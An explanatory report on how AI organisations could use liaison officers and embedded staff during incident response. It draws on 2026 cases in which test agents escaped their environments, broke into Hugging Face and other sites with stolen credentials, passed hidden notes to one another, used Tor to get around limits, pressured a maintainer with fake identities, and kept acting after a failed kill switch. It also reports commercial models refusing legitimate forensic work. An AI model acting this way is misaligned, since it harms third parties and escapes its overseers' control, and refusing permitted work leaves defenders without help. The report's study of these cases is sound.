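# Liaison officers and embedded staff for coordinating incident response between AI organisations

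## Why separate AI organisations have to coordinate during an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm or unauthorised access. Incident response means detecting the event, containing it, investigating it, recovering from it and learning from it. A company can do most of this alone when everything happens on its own computers. But in many of the incidents of 2026, agents reached computers that belonged to somebody else. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In mid-July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, as The Korea Times recounted in *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*.

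After an event like that, the facts are spread across organisations that have no authority over one another. One way to bring the facts together is for the organisations to place staff inside one another. A liaison officer works inside another organisation, represents their own employer there, and carries information and requests in both directions. Liaison officers are one kind of embedded staff, meaning people who work inside another organisation for a sustained period while their own employer keeps paying them. Armed forces, police and emergency services have long used such staff. Whether AI companies need them depends on what each organisation can see, what it can stop, and where the exchange between them fails.

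### Who can see what, and who can stop what

Six kinds of organisation regularly hold a piece of an AI incident.

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trains the model (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Training data, the model itself, logs of its own agents | Training runs, its agents' tools and internet access, a planned release |
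| Model host, which stores models and code for others (Hugging Face) | Requests and logins on its own servers | Accounts, credentials and downloads on its own site |
| Cloud provider, which rents out computers | Which customer rents which machines, and the traffic leaving them | The machines and the customer's account |
| Testing contractor, which builds test environments for developers | The design of the test, its network settings, the record of each run | The test and its connection to the internet |
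| Independent evaluator, which assesses models from outside | Whatever the developer opens to it, plus public traces | Its own tests |
| Government institute, which tests models for a state | Its own tests, and whatever companies report to it | Its own tests |

The developer has the longest entries in the table, but it still cannot see everything. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by 2 October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn how far the activity went. Shutdown controls can also fail. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed to halt a model, which ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers also cannot switch off a copy of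 a model that somebody else has downloaded.

Testing contractors matter because they set the boundary between a test and the real internet. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, once gave a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that in a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because the environment had internet access. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes an incident at Irregular that OpenAI disclosed. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration provided it anyway, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a weakness in a real website. OpenAI said the model had treated the site as part of the simulation. In such cases, the contractor has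 the network settings, the developer has the model, and only the website's owner is certain to know that the site is real.

Sometimes the organisation whose website was targeted writes the public account. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not access any private data.

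Independent evaluators often start with even less information. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, went through thousands of requests to a web security service and found agents probing university and government sites in the United States and Australia, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Evaluators see more when a developer lets them inside, but the founder of one safety research group pointed out that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

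### The stages of a response

In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the response was split between organisations, and at each stage someone outside AISI had something it lacked. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times on seven models. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI traced most of them to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

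AISI's security team detected the behaviour on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. An agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The behaviour had begun as early as 25 July. Someone outside AISI, the maintainer of an open-source project, had other evidence of it. The agent had invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept malicious code.

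AISI then investigated, declared an incident and contained it within roughly an hour of discovery. It could move that fast because the agents were running in its own research environment, but it had no control beyond that environment. The maintainer, not AISI, could refuse the malicious code, and did. One agent had also left behind account credentials, which agents in later runs found and reused. Stopping a run leaves such an account open, so the service that issued it has to close it.

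The investigation lasted months and needed the developer, because AISI had the record of its runs while Anthropic had the model and its training history. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reported in a review published on 23 October that Mythos 5 was hard to turn back once it had started the attack, even when Anthropic told it that the developers on the other end were real people.

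Recovery from the incident depended on people whom nobody had warned. An agent had used a file-transfer service to send messages and files to real people, and some of the messages contained harmful code. Finding out whether a recipient had run the code would require checking that recipient's own machine. To apply lessons from the incident, AISI can change the access it gives to agents under test, but only the developers can change how the models behave. Anthropic said that its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions.

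Information sharing and incident reporting are easy to confuse with coordinating a response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Both help, but a company could do both conscientiously while an incident continued, because a report to a ministry does not, for example, revoke a stolen password at a model host.

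### Not knowing, not passing on, not acting

Coordination can fail in three ways: a company may not know something, may know it but not share it, or may share it and get no action. These failures need different remedies, but the public debate about "disclosure" tends to treat them as one problem.

An affected organisation often doesn't know that an AI agent was involved, because an agent's request looks much like anyone else's. On 18 July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. According to the Associated Press timeline, Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's agents only after opening its own investigation,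 according to a statement quoted in Willison (2026).

An organisation that finds traces of an incident may still not know whose agents left them. Transluce, an outside lab, found apparent hacking attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada from 28 May and 9 June, and reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had already attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI, which had the logs that might confirm or rule out the match, said it was reviewing the findings.

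The clearest possible example of an AI company failing to pass on information about an incident comes from Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal that holds health statistics but no individual medical records. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to Australian officials cited by Mint. It is unclear from these dates how long OpenAI knew about the access before notifying the agency. The Australian government still called the disclosure inadequate, and on 10 November it announced plans for a law requiring frontier AI companies to notify it of incidents rapidly, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. The plan does not yet define what counts as an incident.

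Delays of that length are not unusual. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The figure excludes incidents that never became public. It also counts from the action rather than its discovery, so it too combines time when the company didn't know about the problem with time when it knew but hadn't disclosed it. Perhaps more important for responders, the disclosures often left out details they need. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

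Not acting is the hardest of the three to document, since a company that ignored a warning has little reason to announce it. Suppose a model host tells a developer that a stolen credential in the host's logs seems to lead back to the developer's agents. The message reaches an analyst who believes it but has no authority to halt an expensive training run, and whose manager wants proof first. Both companies now know about the credential, but the agents keep running. More information would not help much, because the analyst lacks delegated authority, meaning the set of decisions that a representative may make for their organisation without asking first.

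An embedded person would probably help least with facts that neither organisation has noticed, though they might ask a question that insiders had not thought to ask. The case for embedding someone is stronger when one organisation has information that people in the other need, or when someone has to keep pressing a request until it is answered.

Separate AI organisations find it hard to coordinate during an incident for three reasons. Each has its own chain of command, so a liaison officer from one company can ask another to stop a system but cannot order it to. They also follow different procedures, with different thresholds for what counts as an incident and different deadlines for reporting it. Finally, rivals keep secrets from each other, which makes it awkward to have a competitor's employee in an incident room. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025)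 describes AI companies as competing in a "furious race" and counts that race among the barriers to safety work.

### What exists as of December 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the discussions began in July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Bloomberg report, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown of development. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the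 guise of safety, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

By late September the talks had produced a plan for the three companies to launch a body of their own, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors, as Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*; its enforcement powers remained undecided. A news search on 4 December 2026 found no report of a launch. Even if the body starts on time, common reporting standards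 would mainly address the failure to pass facts on, and would not by themselves place one company's staff inside another.

Other commitments address incidents more directly but give little detail on how to carry them out. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong so that the signatories can "formulate collective responses to emerging threats". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta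 had not signed, and it was unclear how the promises would be enforced.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's models. Such a deal would be close to an exchange of access, but still some way from stationing staff at each other's offices. Two news searches and a web search on 4 December 2026 found no standing exchange of liaison officers between rival AI developers, though the companies could have an unannounced arrangement.

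## How OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 and stayed active there until 13 July. The two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's only on 20 July, three days after OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, so readers can follow who knew what on each day and consider whether a liaison officer would have changed anything.

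Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, which is the company's account of its own conduct. However, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also studied the agents' behaviour separately, after six days on OpenAI's premises, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

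The break-in began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents taking the test inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and they used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get in.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the internet access around that date. Also on 26 May, agents used leaked access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time, and the company says it has no evidence linking the episode to the July intrusion.

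On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and on 5 July responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

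Other responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about it or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Information was therefore not reaching the right people within OpenAI even before any question of telling another company arose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes some warnings that the company missed and others that it failed to act on. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it has since begun to centralise its incident response.

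OpenAI did tell one outside company, JFrog, about part of the problem. On 6 July it reported the flaw in JFrog's server software. Security teams normally report a flaw to the vendor because the vendor can fix it. No company was as obvious a choice to tell about agents that kept escaping from a test, and nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target.

### Hugging Face investigates an unknown attacker

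Hugging Face's security systems produced alerts during the intrusion, but its staff did not connect them at the time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the technology firm noze. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from an outside machine the agents had been using as a base, according to a passage from Hugging Face that skybrian reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

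Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on Thursday 16 July. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. It had closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not which model powered them. Hugging Face said it could be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test.

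After learning of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI saw itself as a possible victim, so it had no reason to ask whether the attacker might be one of its own systems.

The sources give different dates for this first contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July in his account of OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI's later technical report explicitly states that the contact came the day after the disclosure, so 17 July is the better date. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported for Reuters on 24 July that the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people familiar with the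 investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article had "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

Both accounts could be true. A customer's question about its data may go to a support desk or an account manager, and Wolf may have been counting only conversations between the people handling the attack. If so, OpenAI's question of 17 July may never have reached Hugging Face's investigators.

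OpenAI's own investigation started on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts on the research network at 12:03 UTC. Agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which the company describes as a separate line of activity from the one that led to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that Sunday, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done the weekend before.

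### The match on 20 July

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service, which the agents had used to stash material. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion, and that it had also come across the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's software server in its investigation.

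Security teams call such traces indicators. A hostname, an account name or a stolen credential can link activity in one place to an incident in another. The two credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two attackers can find the same leaked password. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face could confirm all this from its own records, without seeing OpenAI's logs.

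The contact on 20 July succeeded where the one on 17 July had not, most plausibly because OpenAI now had specific credentials that Hugging Face could look up. On 17 July it had asked a general question about its data. The lookup revealed that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion, which neither had set out to ask about.

The public learned of the connection a day after the companies did. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an agent framework without naming a developer. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record. OpenAI then contributed to the technical timeline that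 Hugging Face published on 27 July. The companies seem to have cooperated readily once they knew they were investigating the same intrusion. But Hugging Face mainly hosts other organisations' models, so the case is weak evidence about how two rival developers would behave.

### Commercial models refused much of the forensic work

Hugging Face had a second problem that a contact at another company might have eased. It first tried using commercial AI models to help it read the thousands of events in the attack log. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives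 us 7 bullets*.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face said that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. It is unclear how much time it lost to the refusals before the switch, but they probably did not much delay the discovery that it and OpenAI were investigating the same intrusion.

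A contact at Anthropic could perhaps have got the work unblocked. Developers can run their models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the intrusion. Deciding who should get such an exception is harder, because an attacker could pose as a victim. Someone at the provider who already knew Hugging Face's security staff could have confirmed within minutes that the request was real, but would also have needed the authority to approve an exception, or quick access to somebody who had it. A provider can switch off a separate filter for one customer fairly easily, but if the model itself has learned to refuse, that might not be enough, and the provider may have to offer a different version.

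Hugging Face also had reason to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, because this kept the attacker's data and the live credentials in the log inside the company. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A company that prepares like this doesn't need a favour from a provider during an emergency, so the refusals are a fairly weak argument for liaison officers. A contact at Anthropic would also have known nothing about OpenAI's agents.

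### Would a liaison officer have made a difference?

The published dates suggest that a liaison officer would probably not have helped before 13 July. If Hugging Face had kept an officer at OpenAI since the spring, the officer would have had no warning to pass on, because OpenAI had not recognised that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Even an officer who sat with the leaders of incident response would not have heard about the message board, because those leaders did not know about it. At best, the officer might have happened to ask on 6 July, after the server compromise, whether any agents had been using Hugging Face. A search of the logs could then have turned up the repository from May. That might have made OpenAI more cautious about resuming its tests the next day, but it is a lot to expect from one question.

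An OpenAI liaison officer at Hugging Face would have done no better during the attack. Hugging Face had not connected its own alerts, so it had nothing to show the officer until the intrusion was ending or over.

The chances of connecting the two investigations were better on 17 July, when both companies knew that an intrusion had happened and were in contact about it. Several indicators could have linked the investigations by then, though Hugging Face may not have found all of them yet.

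| Possible link | At OpenAI on 17 July | At Hugging Face on 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname of OpenAI's server | Known, since the server was its own | Date of discovery unknown; known by 20 July |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | In the agents' messages since 11 July, but staff had not found them | Known, at least in part; replacement under way by 16 July |
| Account on the outside storage service | In use by agents since 9 July, but staff had not identified it | Date of discovery unknown; known by 20 July |
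| ExploitGym | Known as a test that had set off an alert on 27 June | Agents had taken solutions to it; date of recognition unknown |

The hostname would have been the quickest way to connect the two investigations, because OpenAI's staff could have recognised it on sight. But the published accounts do not establish when Hugging Face first had it. OpenAI's report gives no date, and the public replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* omits hostnames or replaces them with generic ones. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs while it was stopping the intrusion, so it may have had the hostname on its disks by 13 July. However, the agents had encrypted many of their commands, which Hugging Face had to decipher, and the hostname may not have looked like OpenAI's to an outsider. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it did not know which model was behind the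 attack, so it had probably either not yet read the hostname or not understood what it was.

ExploitGym might have connected the two investigations even without the hostname. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. An ordinary criminal has little use for the answers to an AI test. If Hugging Face had noticed this by 17 July and mentioned it to someone on OpenAI's security team, that person would have had good reason to check what OpenAI's own ExploitGym agents had been doing. The test's name alone would not have proved a connection, since other organisations may have been running the same test, but sharing it would have been much less sensitive than sharing a list of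 stolen credentials.

For any of this to work, Hugging Face's investigators would have had to receive OpenAI's question and trust the person asking. They were dealing with an unknown attacker and had already gone to law enforcement, so they had good reason not to send indicators to every customer who asked. Somebody at OpenAI would then have had to search the company's logs on the assumption that OpenAI might be the source. A liaison officer whom the investigators already knew could have helped with all of this, and could have kept asking until OpenAI ran the search. But a named security contact at each company, with an agreed way to compare indicators safely, might have worked just as well. On 20 July the companies made the match within a day, and their accounts don't mention any embedded staff.

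If the comparison had succeeded on 17 July, OpenAI would have learned that its agents had broken into another company. This was about two days before the agents escalated their attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI would probably have stopped the tests, as it did within hours on 19 July, and the agents would then have had no chance to read the 956 secrets. It might have kept testing, since it had let a run continue on 27 June and restarted its tests after the compromise of 5 July. But a confirmed break-in at another company would have been much harder to treat as a problem internal to the test.

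Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have achieved more than any liaison officer. OpenAI now uses a system that monitors its models' written reasoning as they work. The company says that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate of a tool it built afterwards, and an alert helps only if the people on call act on it. But if the estimate is right, OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion, whereas comparing indicators on 17 July would only have shortened what followed.

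Connecting the two investigations earlier would also have helped people outside both companies. Files that the agents had put in the outside storage account were publicly accessible until OpenAI began removing them after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI eventually found that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, according to Forlini, and on 28 July it was still promising to notify the services' owners.

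## What a liaison officer does and how the role differs from other embedded staff

Armed forces have written down in detail what a liaison officer should do, and AI companies could borrow much of it. The US Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force shared one guide, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *JTF Liaison Handbook* (1998). A JTF, or joint task force, is a headquarters that combines units from several services. The center's *JTF LNO Integration* (2003) replaced the handbook but kept nearly the same account of the role ("LNO" means liaison officer).

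In this doctrine, a liaison officer is one commander's personal and official representative at another commander's headquarters. Liaison officers work among the host's staff but stay in their own commander's chain of command. Marine Corps University's *1-20 Liaison Officers* adds that commanders trust these officers to make recommendations and estimates when communications fail.

The officer's four functions are to monitor, coordinate, advise and assist. Monitoring means following what both organisations are doing and how each affects the other. Coordinating means helping the two staffs fit their plans together, for instance by swapping procedures, organisation charts and report formats early on. The officer advises the host on what the sending organisation can and cannot do. Assisting means carrying information between the two and attending the host's meetings, so that people there don't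 base decisions on wrong assumptions about the sender. For example, a Hugging Face officer at OpenAI could have explained how quickly Hugging Face can cancel a stolen credential and which of its logs would show who had used it.

The Air Land Sea Application Center also says that a liaison officer should not fill a regular shift in the host's operations room or become a full-time planner, because either job would leave too little time for the four functions. Telling the officer something also does not count as official notice. If the host's operations chief tells the officer that an operation's start time has changed, the chief must still publish the order. By the same logic, a developer that mentions a stolen password to a model host's liaison officer should still notify the host's security team.

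Military doctrine fits AI companies imperfectly because it mainly covers officers whom an army or navy component sends to a joint headquarters, where one person commands everyone. It also covers exchanges between neighbouring units, with civilian organisations and with allied forces, which are closer to the position of two companies. With allies, it recommends that each side send an officer to the other. Such exchanges can also have a political purpose. The Center credits liaison officers with helping to hold the coalition together during the Gulf War, and says their presence can be evidence of commitment whatever the operational need. Two AI companies could likewise exchange officers mainly to show regulators that they cooperate, and get little practical help from the exchange.

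### Before, during and after a posting

Before leaving, the officer learns what the commander at home intends, what each part of the home staff needs to know, and how both organisations work. The officer also prepares a briefing on the home organisation's capabilities and limits. Commanders have to balance thorough preparation against early arrival, because an officer who arrives late has less chance to influence plans. The Air Land Sea Application Center generally prefers to send the officer sooner, so that the officer knows the host before anything critical happens.

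On arrival, the officer reports to the host's commander, collects the host's procedures, works out which meetings to attend and agrees a schedule for reporting home. Both sides should be able to reach the officer at any hour. During the posting, the officer keeps a journal of every report sent, action taken and piece of information exchanged. Public accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke in July, and a journal like this could have resolved the discrepancy.

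At the end of a posting, the officer hands over to any replacement, discusses unresolved problems with the host and writes a report. The officer also returns classified papers to the sending organisation or shreds them. Harrison Morgan, a US Army captain who served as a liaison officer in Lithuania, wrote for the Modern War Institute that the most important final task is to state clearly what the officer did and did not learn.

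Both organisations have obligations to the officer. The sender should explain the mission, provide equipment and usually pay the costs. It should also specify which decisions the officer may make, preferably in writing and with a copy to the host. Headquarters tend to give their liaison officers too many detailed plans and slides, but the officers need the overall picture and regular access to the commander. Morgan recommends that one person on the home staff receive all the officer's reports and pass questions back.

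The host should provide a desk, working communications, a telephone directory, its written procedures and a list of the meetings the officer should attend. It should also make one senior person responsible for the officer. The Air Land Sea Application Center suggests the chief of staff, who can get the officer in to see the commander. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the head of security or whoever runs incident response, since a junior account manager probably couldn't get the officer into an incident room at night.

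### The same title for a different post

American emergency services use the title "liaison officer" for a member of the host's own team. They manage fires, floods and other emergencies under the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way of organising people from many agencies around one incident. Sometimes several agencies run an incident together under a unified command, setting common objectives while each keeps its own authority. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, teaches that the liaison officer is the incident command's point of contact for organisations outside the unified command. The liaison officer belongs to the command staff, along with a public information officer and a safety officer, and reports to the incident commander.

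The outside organisations send their own delegates. The ICS Resource Center's *Glossary of Related Terms* calls such a delegate an agency representative. This person has authority to make decisions about the home agency's part in the incident and reports to the liaison officer. An "agency" can be a private business.

If OpenAI had sent an engineer to Hugging Face's offices on 17 July, an army officer would have called that engineer OpenAI's liaison officer. A fire chief would have called the engineer an agency representative and expected Hugging Face to supply the liaison officer.

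The different meanings of "liaison officer" could cause trouble if an AI incident brings in a government agency that works under ICS. If a company and the agency each promise to "provide a liaison officer", both may appoint someone to receive visitors and neither may send anyone. Or the company may send an officer in the military sense, who can carry messages but decide very little, when the agency expects someone who can commit the company's engineers. They can avoid both problems by writing down who will travel and what that person may decide.

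### Five roles compared

Three other roles are easy to confuse with these two. A secondee does the receiving organisation's work under its direction while still employed by the sender. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company to examine its models and safety practices, as evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do under agreements made in 2026. An on-call contact answers from home when another organisation rings, and isn't embedded.

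| Role | Who employs the person? | Who directs the work? | What may the person see? | What may the person commit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer (military sense) | Sending organisation | Sending organisation | Meetings and documents that the host opens for liaison | Only what the sender has authorised |
| Agency representative (ICS) | The outside agency or company | The home agency, through the incident's liaison officer | Information about the incident that bears on the agency's part in it | The agency's participation, within its delegated authority |
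| Secondee | Sending organisation | Receiving organisation | Whatever the assigned job requires | Nothing for the sender; for the host, whatever the job allows |
| Embedded evaluator | The outside assessor | The outside assessor, within the agreed terms of access | Models, records and staff that the agreement covers | The assessor's own findings, but no action by the company |
| On-call contact | Own organisation | Own organisation | Own organisation's systems, plus whatever the caller shares | Whatever the on-call post allows, often only an internal alert |

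In military doctrine, the closest equivalent to a secondee is an augmentee, who fills a post on the host's staff and, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center, has no authority to make decisions for the home unit. Doctrine also describes a "representative", a specialist who works for the sender and joins the host's planning for short periods when asked. An AI company could use that arrangement for an engineer who helps read a set of logs for two days but has no general duty to follow the host's work.

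A person can drift from one role into another. Incident teams are usually short of people who can read logs, so a host might ask a visiting liaison officer to help for a night. If that night turns into a week, the officer has become a secondee. The officer then sees raw data that the host never meant to show an outside representative, and misses the meetings that the sender is relying on the officer to attend.

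### A secondee who finds a danger to their employer

The roles are harder to separate when the information is urgent. For example, an engineer seconded from a model host to a developer's security team might search the developer's logs and find a working password for her own employer's servers. Her manager at the developer might want to finish the investigation before telling anyone outside.

A liaison officer in the secondee's position would be there to pass on this kind of fact, within the agreed limits on disclosure. The first question doctrine tells liaison officers to ask about new information is whether their own unit knows it. But the secondee is there to do the developer's work, and the developer let her read its logs on that understanding. If she rings her old team, they can cancel the password within minutes, but the developer may then, with some reason, bar secondees from its logs.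 If she stays silent, her employer might suffer a break-in that she could have prevented.

Under these definitions, the developer should send the warning, because it has the evidence and directs her work. She should therefore take the password to her manager at once and ask the developer to notify the host. The definitions don't cover what she should do if the manager refuses. Doctrine describes augmentees only as an "indirect link" to their home organisation, which gives her little guidance while the password still works.

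The two organisations would have to agree on an answer before the secondment began. They could name a senior person at the developer whom she may approach without going through her manager. They could also set a short deadline, after which she may tell her employer to replace the password without saying how she learned that it needed replacing. This warning would protect the host and reveal fairly little about the developer's investigation.

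Calling the secondee a liaison officer from the start would not have helped, because the developer would have expected her to report home and would probably have shown her much less. Organisations that want both wide access and prompt warnings may need two people: a secondee who works on the logs and a liaison officer who is allowed to pass on agreed kinds of warning.

### Why organisations create go-betweens

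In the 1970s, the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith offered an explanation, based on information, of when ordinary management stops being enough and a go-between becomes worthwhile. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has, as Daft and Lengel (1986) recount in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*. When work is predictable, people can follow rules and refer the occasional exception to a manager. As uncertainty grows, exceptions pile up until managers cannot deal with them in time.

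Galbraith thought an organisation could respond in two broad ways. It could reduce its need for information, for instance by allowing more time or by giving each unit everything it needs to work alone. Hugging Face's advice that defenders keep a capable AI model on their own machines is an example. Or the organisation could handle more information, for instance by letting people in different departments deal with one another directly instead of through their bosses. Galbraith ranked the ways of doing this from least to most expensive: direct contact between two managers, then a liaison role when two departments have a lot to settle, then task forces, permanent teams and full-time integrators.

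An integrator's job is to get departments with different outlooks to work together. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) studied integrators in ten American companies, six making plastics, two food and two containers. Using interviews and questionnaires, they measured how far departments such as research, production and sales differed in their goals, time horizons and ways of working (differentiation), and how well the departments worked together (integration). They then compared both with the companies' commercial performance.

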